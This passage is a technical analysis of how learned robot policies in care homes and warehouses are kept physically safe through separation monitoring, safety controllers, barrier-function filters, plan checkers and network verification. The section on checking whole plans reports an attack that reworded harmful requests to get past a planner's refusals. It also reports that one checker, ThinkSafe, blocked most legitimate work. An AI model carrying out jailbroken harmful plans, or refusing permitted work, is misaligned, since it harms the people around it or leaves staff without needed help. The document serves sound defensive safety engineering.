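In a kitchen with 1.5 metres between its worktops, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a cook who takes up 50 centimetres can be at most 40 centimetres apart as they pass. Bricher and Müller note that a person's assumed speed rises to 2 metres per second at distances below half a metre. At that speed, the cook could cover 20 centimetres during the reaction time, and the allowances take up the other 20. The robot therefore has to stand still until the cook moves away, even if the cook stays there chopping vegetables for ten minutes.

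More precise tracking could reduce these delays. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that calculate every position the robot and the person could reach in the next few moments. These methods let a robot keep working about 20 centimetres from someone, but they need continuous measurements of the person's pose. Such measurements are difficult to guarantee in a kitchen, where a worktop or the robot's own arm can hide the person's hand.

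The method can't allow tasks that require touch, such as helping a resident put on a cardigan, because the distance has to fall to zero while the robot is moving. For these tasks, the manufacturer has to switch to contact limits when the person is close. Bricher and Müller's experimental system does this by slowing the robot to a speed that meets the force and pressure limits instead of stopping it. This could work for handing someone an empty bowl with a rounded rim. A robot carrying an open pot of hot soup should put it down out of the resident's reach and let a care worker serve the soup.

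The formula also assumes that people don't move faster than expected and that the sensor can detect them far enough away. If a visiting child runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the protective distance in the example rises from 1.3 to 2.0 metres. Someone who steps through a doorway half a metre from the robot is already too close when the sensor first detects them. The manufacturer would have to make the robot slow down near doors and corners, or put extra sensors on the far side of them.

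### Why the limit doesn't depend on the instruction

The formula contains distances, speeds and times, but not what the robot was asked to do. If an assessor tests the stop at the highest speed and with the load that makes braking hardest, the result also applies to untested requests. However, this only protects people from being hit by the moving robot. It doesn't prevent the robot from leaving a pot on the edge of a table or giving soup to the wrong resident.

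Keeping distance and stopping safely depend partly on keeping the safety function independent of the learned policy. Engineers usually do this with a *safety controller*, a separate computer with a small, fixed program. The controller reads the distance sensor directly and can limit or stop the motors whatever the policy commands. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe an arrangement in which observer systems outside the robot do the monitoring.

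A separate computer isn't enough if the policy can still affect what the controller receives. The policy might make the robot hold a large tray in front of the scanner, so the assessor should check whether any arm position or load can block it. The policy might also signal to the controller that the robot is carrying soup and needs a gentle stop. If that signal is wrong, the controller may choose the wrong braking distance. The manufacturer can avoid relying on the signal by always allowing enough distance for the gentlest stop, though this makes the robot slower.

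### Stopping can cause an injury

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the robot's motors. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop keeps the motors powered even after the robot has halted, so it can hold its position.

Category 0 is attractive because it needs no working software once the power is off. It suits an arm whose brakes engage automatically when the power fails, but it may be dangerous for other robots, as the table shows.

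| Situation | What an immediate power cut could do | A safer way to stop | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot with empty arms | Little, if the brakes engage automatically | Brake at once | Nothing about the task |
| Two-legged robot walking | Make it fall on someone | Kneel or sit, then cut the power | Its balance and where people are |
| Robot holding an open pot | Spill or drop the soup | Slow gently and put the pot down | That the pot is open, and where there is a clear surface |
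| Robot helping a resident to stand | Let the resident fall | Lower the resident back into the chair | How much weight it is supporting, and where the chair is |

Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* explains that humanoids, unlike fixed industrial robots, need continuous active control to stay balanced. If a humanoid 1.75 metres tall falls, it could hit someone almost 1.75 metres from its feet. An assessor who can't rule out a fall might therefore have to add the robot's height to the protective distance. In the example, this would increase the distance from 1.3 metres to about 3 metres, which is more space than many kitchens have.

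The last two situations make it harder to keep the controller independent of the learned policy. A small, fixed program can apply the brakes, but putting down a pot or lowering a resident takes perception and skilled movement. If the learned policy has to provide these during a stop, it becomes part of the safety function. The manufacturer can avoid this by requiring a locked lid on the pot and excluding physical support of residents from the robot's limits of use.

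In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that engineers must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when its permission to act is withdrawn. This is fairly easy for a fixed list of jobs. For novel instructions, engineers would need a few general exit states, such as lowering any load onto a stable surface, and would have to restrict the robot to tasks it can end in one of those ways.

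### How Agility changed Digit

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed the safety system for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. By the third generation, the robot's only functional safety device was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this meant the robot would fall if communication failed.

Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot that could intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if communication fails, and a handheld control for the customer's staff. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, and that the controller's safety functions correspond to performance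 level d.

Agility still didn't consider this enough to guarantee people's safety, so it has kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers. This part of the account is fairly credible because barriers make the product less attractive. Agility's chief business officer says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots.

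In September 2026, the company unveiled its fifth-generation robot, Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

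Kneeling reduces how far the robot can fall, but it takes time. If it takes 1.5 seconds, someone walking towards the robot covers 2.4 metres before the robot has finished kneeling, and a person coming round a corner may be much closer. Additional sensors in the building could give the robot more warning. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on monitoring beyond Digit's own sensors and on a handheld stop control. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

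Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would show with 95% confidence only that such failures occur less than once in about 22,000 hours, a rate in the range for performance level a. The robots were also earlier models working behind barriers, so their record provides little evidence about how reliably Digit 5 will detect and avoid people.

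### A certified arm without a fence

The Mantis MR-1 is an industrial arm that works without a fence. SGS Fimko, part of the testing company SGS, has already certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, according to D2P Magazine, which relies mainly on Mantis's press release. Mantis announced the certification in February 2026. The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second, carry 5 kilograms and reach 90 centimetres. Its built-in sensors monitor moving objects within its operating range, and it adjusts its speed in response. Mantis states that all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d.

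This is a useful example because the protection doesn't seem to depend on the arm's task. But it's a much easier case than Digit. A fixed arm can't fall on anyone, and it can only hit people within its reach. Its sensors also monitor objects in general, so the arm may not need to tell a person from a trolley, since it can stop for both.

The certificate also covers less than the description "safe out of the box" suggests, because it applies to the arm but not to its tool, its load or the workplace. For example, a certified arm that reliably stops for people can still throw a bowl it has gripped badly.

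### When a neural network detects people

Stopping for every object works less well in a dining room, where the robot would keep stopping for chairs and trolleys. A neural network that recognises people in camera images could let the robot stop only for people. But if the network classifies a resident as a chair, the robot may not stop. The network is therefore part of a safety function, and in the EU the manufacturer may need a notified body to assess it.

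Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of network for this purpose. One drew a box around a person, another traced the person's outline, a third located joints and the fourth identified individual body parts. A depth camera supplied the images, and the researchers compared the networks' position estimates with those from a motion-capture system. To measure the delay, they flashed a light bulb and timed how long the robot took to slow down.

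The delays required allowances of up to almost 1.4 metres for the person's movement alone, which is the distance a person covers in nearly 0.9 seconds at normal walking speed. The body-part network located people to within about 15 centimetres in depth when they were less than 4 metres from the camera. At 6 metres, the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. The networks also had difficulty with the outstretched arms of people sitting far from the camera, a common posture in a dining room. The system failed to detect people at all when they were in certain poses.

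In a trial with an arm tightening screws on an engine block, the best network still cut the job time by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. The trial involved one person and one task, and the researchers stress that the system is neither certified nor ready for use. The result shows why manufacturers want such detectors, but it's weak evidence that they are safe.

Missed detections are hard to convert into failures per hour because successive misses may not be independent. Suppose a network checks ten images a second and misses a person in one image in 1,000. If the misses were independent, it would miss someone in four consecutive images about once in 28 million hours, a rate in the range for performance level e. But a resident slumped under a blanket looks much the same in each image, so a network that misses them once will probably miss them again. Even if the network detects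 the person in the fourth image, the 0.3-second delay adds nearly 80 centimetres to the protective distance in the example.

### What the AI safety documents ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), helps assessors distinguish between AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment while a conventional safety function protects people, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A network that decides whether the robot stops for a person belongs inside the safety function, but a vision-language-action model can stay outside it if a conventional scanner and controller stop the robot.

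TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into classes by whether existing functional safety standards can apply to them, and into usage levels by their effect on the system. It describes the risk of each combination qualitatively. A large neural network whose output alone determines whether the robot stops would presumably be one of the harder cases to justify. The same network would be easier to justify if it only made the robot slow down earlier and a scanner could still stop the robot.

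If developers can't show directly that an AI system meets existing standards, TR 5469 offers a three-stage approach with acceptance criteria. It also identifies some basic obstacles: developers may have no complete specification to test against, tests cover only some situations, and performance may drift over time. A high average score therefore isn't enough for a person detector, so the manufacturer should report missed detections separately for people who are standing, sitting, lying on the floor or partly hidden.

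The report's possible safeguards include switching away from the AI when something detects a problem, keeping its behaviour within fixed limits, and using redundant systems. Redundancy works best if the systems fail for different reasons. Two networks trained on the same images may both miss the resident under the blanket, while a laser scanner can still measure the distance to the wheelchair.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the draft specification TS 22440 as having almost the same scope, but with requirements instead of guidance. Agility, which is contributing to the draft, wants manufacturers to measure how well the AI performs and how reliably they can detect its failures. It also wants them to monitor robots after deployment for new conditions and declining performance. Both ideas are sensible, but an assessor would also need a limit on how many people the AI can fail to detect.

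### What NVIDIA's platform provides

In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which supplies hardware and software for building such systems. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computer has a main section for AI and a separate *safety island* with its own power, clocks and connections. This separation is meant to keep safety functions working if the main section fails. Agility is using IGX Thor to run person detection on Digit 5.

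Halos also includes a reference design for cameras mounted in a building. Neural networks track people and vehicles in the images, and another component checks for problems such as a blocked camera or lighting unlike that in the training images. If it finds one, the system falls back on the robot's onboard safety functions. A program with fixed states and rules runs on the safety island and decides whether to stop the robot or change its speed.

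These checks would help in a kitchen where steam might cover a lens. They may be less effective if the image is clear but the network fails to recognise a person in an unusual position, because the image as a whole may look normal.

NVIDIA's main example is a forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo or trailer walls for obstacles, so the system switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions while it is inside a trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area. If someone enters, the system turns those functions back on. This saves time, but if the cameras miss a worker, the functions stay off. A care home should use such cameras only to add warnings and stops, not to cancel them.

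NVIDIA's account mentions several kinds of approval, which cover different parts of the system.

| Part | Status reported by NVIDIA | What someone still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety island | Capable of supporting level 3 of IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard | Whether the complete safety function reaches the required level |
| Halos Core, the basic software | Certified to automotive safety standards, with early access for robotics | Whether it is suitable for the particular robot |
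| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, inspected the safety concept | Whether an actual installation detects people reliably |
| Digit's safety software and AI | Agility is using NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before final outside certification | Whether the finished robot meets the requirements |

NVIDIA says robot makers can reuse its earlier assessments and concentrate on their own software. This could save a lot of work on hardware faults and communication between components, but it can't replace testing the person detector on people like the care home's residents, in the rooms and postures the robot will encounter them in.

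## Checking and correcting the policy's commands while the robot runs

A *runtime safety filter* outside the learned policy checks each plan or command and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. It guards against more accidents than a person detector, which can slow or stop the robot but won't prevent its forearm from sweeping a glass off the worktop.

The filter can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to check whether the next movement would bring the arm too close to something, while a vision-language-action model has to use camera images and a sentence to determine how to lift a pot. Engineers can sometimes prove that a short program never outputs a command that breaks a certain limit, whatever command it receives. If every command has to pass through that program, the limit holds however large the policy is.

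An assessor can test such a claim by replacing the policy with a program that always commands full speed towards a dummy. If the filter works, the robot still won't hit the dummy.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest kind of filter chooses between two controllers. The learned policy moves the robot most of the time, but a monitor switches to a small, trusted backup controller when the policy's next command would lead into danger. The backup might only brake, or it might lower the held object onto a clear surface.

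The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose the care-home robot is rolling towards a worktop at 1 metre per second, the backup can brake at 2.5 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. Braking takes 20 centimetres, and the robot covers 10 centimetres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch when the worktop is 30 centimetres away, because one more step under the policy would leave only the 20 centimetres needed to stop.

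This rule protects the robot for as long as it runs, because the robot starts safely at rest and the monitor accepts a command only if the backup could still stop the robot afterwards. But the monitor can only accept or reject commands, so a policy that has to work close to the worktop would keep triggering the backup, even when a slightly slower movement would have been safe.

### Control barrier functions

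A *control barrier function* lets the filter adjust a command instead of rejecting it. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The *safe set* consists of all states where

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

To prevent collisions, *h* can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus any extra clearance. The filter then limits how fast *h* may fall:

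d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. Far from an obstacle, *h* is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero and must not fall further. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays in the set.

Many commands may meet the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command, *u*_policy:

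minimise ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Suppose a stationary person is 0.5 metres away, α is 1 per second, and the policy commands the robot to move straight towards the person at 0.8 metres per second. *h* would then fall by 0.8 metres per second, but the condition allows only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 metres per second. If the command also included 0.3 metres per second sideways, the filter would leave that part unchanged, because it doesn't bring the robot any closer at that moment. At a distance of 0.2 metres, the limit on approach speed is 0.2 metres per second. Because the limit keeps shrinking with the distance, in theory the robot never reaches the person.

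A larger α delays the intervention. If α is 4 per second, the robot can continue at 0.8 metres per second until it is 20 centimetres away. But it then has to brake at 3.2 m/s² (α times its speed), which is more than the 2.5 m/s² available in the worktop example. The robot would break the condition even though the filter's calculations were correct. An assessor therefore has to check that the robot can carry out the filter's commands, even with its heaviest load.

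The condition gets much harder to meet if the person moves towards the robot. If someone 0.5 metres away approaches at 1.6 metres per second, *h* falls by 1.6 metres per second even if the robot stands still. With α at 1, the robot has to back away at 1.1 metres per second to meet the condition. If there's a wall behind it, no command meets the condition.

### Reachability analysis

Choosing *h* is difficult when a robot can't change speed quickly. A heavy robot may be half a metre from someone and already unable to stop in time. *Reachability analysis* deals with this by calculating which states the robot and the people around it could reach.

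In one version, engineers calculate every state from which the robot can still avoid an accident, and the filter keeps the robot within those states. The most direct way to calculate them is to divide each dimension of the state into steps and check every combination. For a robot moving along a line, the state is its position and speed, so 100 steps in each dimension give 10,000 combinations. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, which give 100¹⁴, or 10²⁸, combinations, too many for any computer to check. Including the people and the soup in the state would add even more.

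A version that needs less computation covers only the next fraction of a second and deliberately overestimates the space everything could occupy. SARA shield, presented in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, does this for robot arms near people. In each control cycle, it takes the next step of the intended movement and adds a complete failsafe movement that brings the arm to rest. It then calculates the space that each part of the arm and each part of the person's body could occupy during both movements.

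If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to take its next step and then stop, and a hand can move at 1.6 metres per second, the hand could be anywhere within 48 centimetres of its current position, plus the measurement error. If the arm and the hand can't meet during that time, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last failsafe movement that the shield verified. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) had already used this method to guarantee that a robot with a learned policy stops before it can collide with a person.

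Handing somebody an object requires a different rule. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes a mode that slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. At that speed, the last 10 centimetres of a handover would take 20 seconds. SARA shield is less restrictive because it calculates whether the arm could clamp the person or only bump into them, and limits the arm's kinetic energy accordingly. In one study the paper cites, serious skin injuries from sharp or edged objects required impacts 5 to 20 times faster when the body part was free to move than when it was trapped.

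The proof assumes that sensors measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system provided these measurements. The paper notes that laser scanners or depth cameras could also provide them, but somebody would have to establish their maximum error. That won't be easy in a dining room, given how badly Bricher and Müller's networks located people far from the camera.

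### Filters on vision-language-action models

Researchers have fitted filters to several large robot policies. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) used a safety layer called ATACOM, which calculates the directions of movement that keep the robot within its limits and adjusts the policy's commands to follow them. The policy issued commands 15 times a second, and the layer updated its corrections 60 times a second.

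In the main experiment, the vision-language-action model π0 controlled an arm that had to pick up objects and put them in a box. The easiest task involved plastic fruit on a table, the next involved a tennis ball about 10 centimetres from a large cardboard box, and the hardest had up to three obstacles. With the layer, the arm stayed within its limits every time, whereas without it the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, even when it completed the task.

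The layer had little effect on the average success rate. Success rose in the easiest task, because hitting the table had been spoiling the robot's grip, and fell most clearly in the hardest. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds with the layer and 23 without it. The experiment shows that the layer can enforce correct limits, but the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves, so it didn't test whether a robot can find those limits.

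The same group also tested the layer on air hockey, where the robot has to move fast without driving its arm into the table. Although the Octo policy had learned from safe demonstrations, it broke the limits when it ran without the layer, but never when it ran with it. In an earlier paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) found that the unfiltered policy's violations increased with further training. This is a good reason not to accept safe training data as evidence that a policy is safe.

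A filter can also make a robot much worse at completing its tasks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, put an obstacle in a robot arm's path and added a filter based on a control barrier function. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. The table shows how often the robot completed each task in 20 runs.

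| Model and task | No filter | Filter, ordinary training | Filter, training on varied routes | Filter, training on detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot collided in every run without the filter and in none with it. But the filter often pushed the arm into positions that the ordinary demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy often couldn't continue from there. Huang and colleagues largely solved this by varying the routes in the demonstrations, either with no obstacle in the way or with detours around one, while keeping the number of demonstrations the same.

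The retrained π0.5 still needed the filter, despite its varied training. When the researchers removed the filter, the arm collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% to 65% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

The table covers 240 filtered runs, none of which had a collision. If the runs are independent and typical, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the true collision rate is below about one in 80 runs. Any further assurance has to come from the filter's mathematics, which covers only what the engineers modelled. They modelled the end of the arm but not the forearm or elbow.

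*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the gripper, wrist and forearm, and handles moving obstacles. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it, and the system encloses it in an ellipsoid that moves with it. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds to check each command, while the policy takes 177 milliseconds to produce a batch of ten commands.

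In simulation, the filter cut the share of runs in which the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share in which the robot touched it from 53.9% to 13.2%. The robot completed about as many tasks with the filter (61.4%) as without it (62.9%). A small physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

These are large improvements, but a robot that touches a forbidden object in 13% of runs is far from safe enough to carry a knife past a resident. The filter did worse than those of Tölle and Huang and their colleagues partly because the task was harder, since cameras had to identify the obstacle and then track it.

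### Filters that depend on what things are

A filter that only measures distance applies the same limits to a sponge as to a cup of water. A *semantic filter* sets its limits according to what the robot is handling and what is nearby. In a design by Brunke and colleagues, a language model proposes these limits and control barrier functions enforce them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites this design and a purely geometric one as ways to make a robot safer without changing its policy.

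Tsai and colleagues report that Brunke's filter restricted a physical robot arm differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. The filter also blocked the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. In such a system, a language model generates the safety rules and a barrier function enforces them. Engineers can prove that the barrier function keeps a spray can away from the stove, but they can only test how often the language model generates that rule.

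Some dangers, such as a stack of bowls about to topple, are hard to express as a distance. Filters in *latent spaces* are meant to learn such dangers from data. One network condenses camera images into a list of numbers, and a second model predicts how the robot's actions will change those numbers. The filter blocks actions predicted to move the numbers towards values associated with failures. This could extend protection to falls and spills, but any proof would cover only the model's predictions, not how the actual bowls behave.

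Other rules depend on the order of events. For example, a knife that has cut raw chicken must be washed before it touches the salad. Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". A system called Safety Chip tracks these rules during a task and rejects actions that would break them. Tsai and colleagues point out that the system assumes the robot's information is correct. A simulator can supply information such as whether a knife is clean, but a real robot has to obtain it itself.

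### Checking whole plans

RoboGuard, which did badly in Obi and colleagues' household tests, checks a planner's intended actions before the robot starts (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). The designer writes a few general rules, such as not physically harming anyone. A language model that never receives the user's request then uses the robot's current map to turn these into specific rules in temporal logic, such as never driving to the spot where a person is standing.

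An ordinary program then checks the plan one action at a time. It tracks which rules the plan has satisfied or broken so far, and accepts the plan only if the plan satisfies every rule by the end. Otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that does.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot's planner with requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit. When they asked plainly, the planner went along with 1.3% of requests on its own and 0.2% with RoboGuard. Under one attack that worded requests to get past the planner's refusals, RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. RoboGuard didn't stop the robot from completing any of the safe tasks.

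Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always follows the specific rules, but not that the rules are right. They trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong rules. Some cases required the language model to recognise, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon. This also explains how RoboGuard could approve nearly all of Obi and colleagues' hazardous household tasks without contradicting the proof.

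*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a system that writes new checks as the robot works. Before each action, a vision-language model looks up similar situations in a memory of past hazards and writes a short test in code, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. If the test detects a danger, the system blocks the action. Another check reviews the robot's recent actions. If the robot has turned on a stove, for instance, the system can require it to turn the stove off within a set number of steps, and insert that action if the robot doesn't.

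The table compares RoboSafe with two other systems, averaged over three kinds of planner in a simulated home.

| System | Hazardous requests carried out | Safe requests completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| ThinkSafe, in which a model judges each action | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

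ThinkSafe looks almost as safe as RoboSafe, but it stops the robot from doing three quarters of its legitimate work, so staff would soon switch it off. An assessor should therefore ask for the first two figures together, measured with the same settings.

RoboSafe's results are better, but it started with eight examples from the benchmark it was tested on, so it may do less well with unfamiliar hazards. It also produced a safe plan for little more than a third of the long tasks, in which dangers such as a forgotten stove build up over several steps, as they do in much of a care home's kitchen work.

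### Two gates

Plan checkers and barrier functions cannot do each other's jobs, so Kim and colleagues propose combining them in an architecture with two gates. A *decision gate* checks each plan and can reject it, request a new one or prompt the user for clarification. An *action gate* checks each motor command and corrects or blocks it. A monitoring layer gives both gates risk estimates, using separate sensors where possible.

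For the soup request, the decision gate would check who is sitting by the window and whether they can safely swallow soup. The action gate would keep the pot level and away from people while the robot carries it.

Kim and colleagues also want the gates to share information. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child comes into the kitchen. A decision gate working alone might reject the plan because a hot object is near a child, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. If the gates share information, the decision gate can instead increase the distance the action gate keeps between the robot and the child from the usual 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and let the robot continue as long as it can keep that distance.

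This fits easily into a control barrier function, because the clearance is part of *h*. If the child is standing 1.5 metres away and α is 1 per second, the usual clearance leaves a margin of 1.2 metres and allows the robot to approach at up to 1.2 metres per second. The larger clearance cuts the margin to 0.5 metres and the speed limit to 0.5 metres per second. The action gate can keep using the same small program with only one number changed.

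The design depends on the gates being independent of the policy. Kim and colleagues say that the gates should not share the policy's parameters and should overlap with it as little as possible in training data, because otherwise both may make the same mistakes. Existing systems aren't always this independent. In Ravichandran and colleagues' experiments, the planner and the model that wrote RoboGuard's rules were both based on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o fails to identify a medicine as dangerous with alcohol, the planner may tell the robot to serve them together and RoboGuard may allow it.

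The gates must also be impossible to bypass. An assessor would have to trace every path a command can take to the motors, including remote control by an operator and any maintenance mode.

Detecting hazards is also slow. On Agarwal's hardware, naming a hazard took about 1.1 seconds and locating it took nearly half a second more. A robot rolling at half a metre per second covers about 80 centimetres in the combined time. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate should apply cautious limits while the decision gate is still working. That seems right, but the robot would then slow down whenever something unfamiliar appears, which could be most of the time in a busy kitchen.

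### Is the protection still valid?

Tsai and colleagues set two conditions that a filter must keep meeting as the situation changes. *Protection validity* means the limits it enforces still match the real danger. *Protection viability* means the robot still has a way to stay within those limits. A proof about the filter's program doesn't establish either condition.

According to Agarwal, the proof for a barrier function requires that the hazard stay still, that the system know the hazard's exact shape and position, that the robot start in a safe state, and that a permitted command always exist. The real system met none of these conditions reliably, so Agarwal treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

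Better sensing would prevent only some collisions. In one test with a moving obstacle, the collision rate fell from 22.4% to 18.4% when the simulator gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movements. The remaining collisions could be due to simplifications in the filter, which didn't cover the elbow or upper arm, only approximated how the protected parts would move, and ignored the obstacle's speed.

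A filter can also protect the wrong object. This happened in six of 624 runs, when the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name for the hazard. That rate, about 1%, is small compared with the other errors here, but at 100 requests a day it would mean about one such error a day. Even correct names wouldn't be enough when the danger comes from a connection between objects, as with the lamp cord caught around a pitcher.

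Cameras may also miss dangers like a pot that is still hot but no longer steaming, so Tsai and colleagues suggest adding other sensors, such as thermal ones. A thermal sensor would probably be easier to certify than a network that guesses temperature from pictures. In the EU, it could also help the manufacturer avoid a dispute about whether machine learning is performing a safety function.

Someone without the authority to do so might also remove a valid limit. Tsai and colleagues want robots to receive safety requirements separately from tasks, with a record of who set each requirement and who may change it. In the care home, a nurse might tell the robot never to bring a certain resident thin liquids. If the resident then asks for tea, the robot should not treat the request as permission to drop the rule.

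### Is there still a safe response?

A correct limit doesn't help if the robot can no longer obey it. The robot with its back to a wall had no permitted command when somebody walked towards it. Limits can also conflict. Suppose a robot is carrying an open pot of soup that spills if it brakes harder than 1 m/s². At 0.8 m/s, the robot needs 32 centimetres to stop without spilling. If a resident steps out 25 centimetres ahead, the robot has to break either the limit on braking or the limit on distance.

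One of an assessor's first questions should be what the filter does when it finds no permitted command. Agarwal's program records the problem and carries out the policy's original command. That is acceptable in a laboratory, where the aim is to collect data, but it removes the protection when the robot is in trouble. SARA shield handles this better because it never takes a step without a verified way to stop. But its fallback brings the arm to rest along its planned path, and stopping may not be enough if the robot is holding soup.

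Tsai and colleagues therefore want robots to predict when they are about to run out of safe responses, and to act before they do. If a resident might step out 25 centimetres in front of the robot, it would have to pass the doorway at no more than 0.7 metres per second to be able to stop without spilling the soup, and slower still to allow for its reaction time and the resident's own movement. The calculation is simple, but the robot has to know about the doorway, the open pot and how hard it can brake before the soup spills.

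## Verifying and testing the learned policy before release

A runtime filter blocks only the dangers that its engineers modelled. The learned policy still determines how the robot grips, tilts and puts down the pot, so an assessor also needs evidence about the policy itself. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence by strength. A formal guarantee is a proof that covers every input within a stated range. Statistical evidence uses trials to set an upper bound on the robot's failure rate. Empirical evidence shows only that the robot did well in some tests. The survey, which covers robots that handle objects over many steps, found limited evidence for methods that try to make the policy itself safe.

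### A proof about a tiny network

A neural network is a long calculation, and *bound propagation* carries it out for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network sets the care-home robot's speed towards a person from the distance *x* between them, in metres. It has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 0.4)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.4)

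speed = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second when the person is 0.2 to 0.6 metres away. Over that range, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.8, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.2. Combining the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂ gives a speed of 0.8, and combining the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂ gives −0.4. The network's output must lie between these two speeds, but this doesn't prove the property because the upper bound is above 0.5. That bound combines values that never occur together, since *h*₁ reaches 0.8 only at a distance of 0.6 metres, where *h*₂ is 0.2, not 0.

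A verifier can tighten the result by splitting the range at 0.4 metres. In the lower half, *h*₂ is always zero, so the speed lies between 0 and 0.4. In the upper half, both units are active, and the verifier can keep their formulas instead of just their ranges:

speed = (2*x* − 0.4) − 2(*x* − 0.4) = 0.4

The speed therefore never exceeds 0.4 metres per second. The proof covers every distance in the range, including all those that nobody tested.

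Splitting takes a lot of computation. Each unit that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so twenty such units can produce about a million.

### Following the robot step by step

Each movement the robot makes changes the network's next input, so a safe speed at one moment doesn't prove that the robot will stay safe. *Closed-loop verification* starts from a range of situations and calculates, step by step, what the network could output and how the robot could then move. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) lists several tools that do this for networks whose input is a few numbers, such as position and speed.

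Suppose the robot starts 0.5 to 0.6 metres from a stationary person, and the tiny network updates its speed every half-second. The network first commands 0.4 metres per second, which brings the robot to between 0.3 and 0.4 metres away. It then commands between 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second, so the robot moves another 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A verifier that subtracts one range from the other would calculate a remaining distance of 0.1 to 0.3 metres. The robot actually stops exactly 0.2 metres away every time, because the network commands a higher speed when the robot is farther from the person. The verifier therefore could not prove that the robot always stays at least 0.2 metres away, and its error could grow with every further step.

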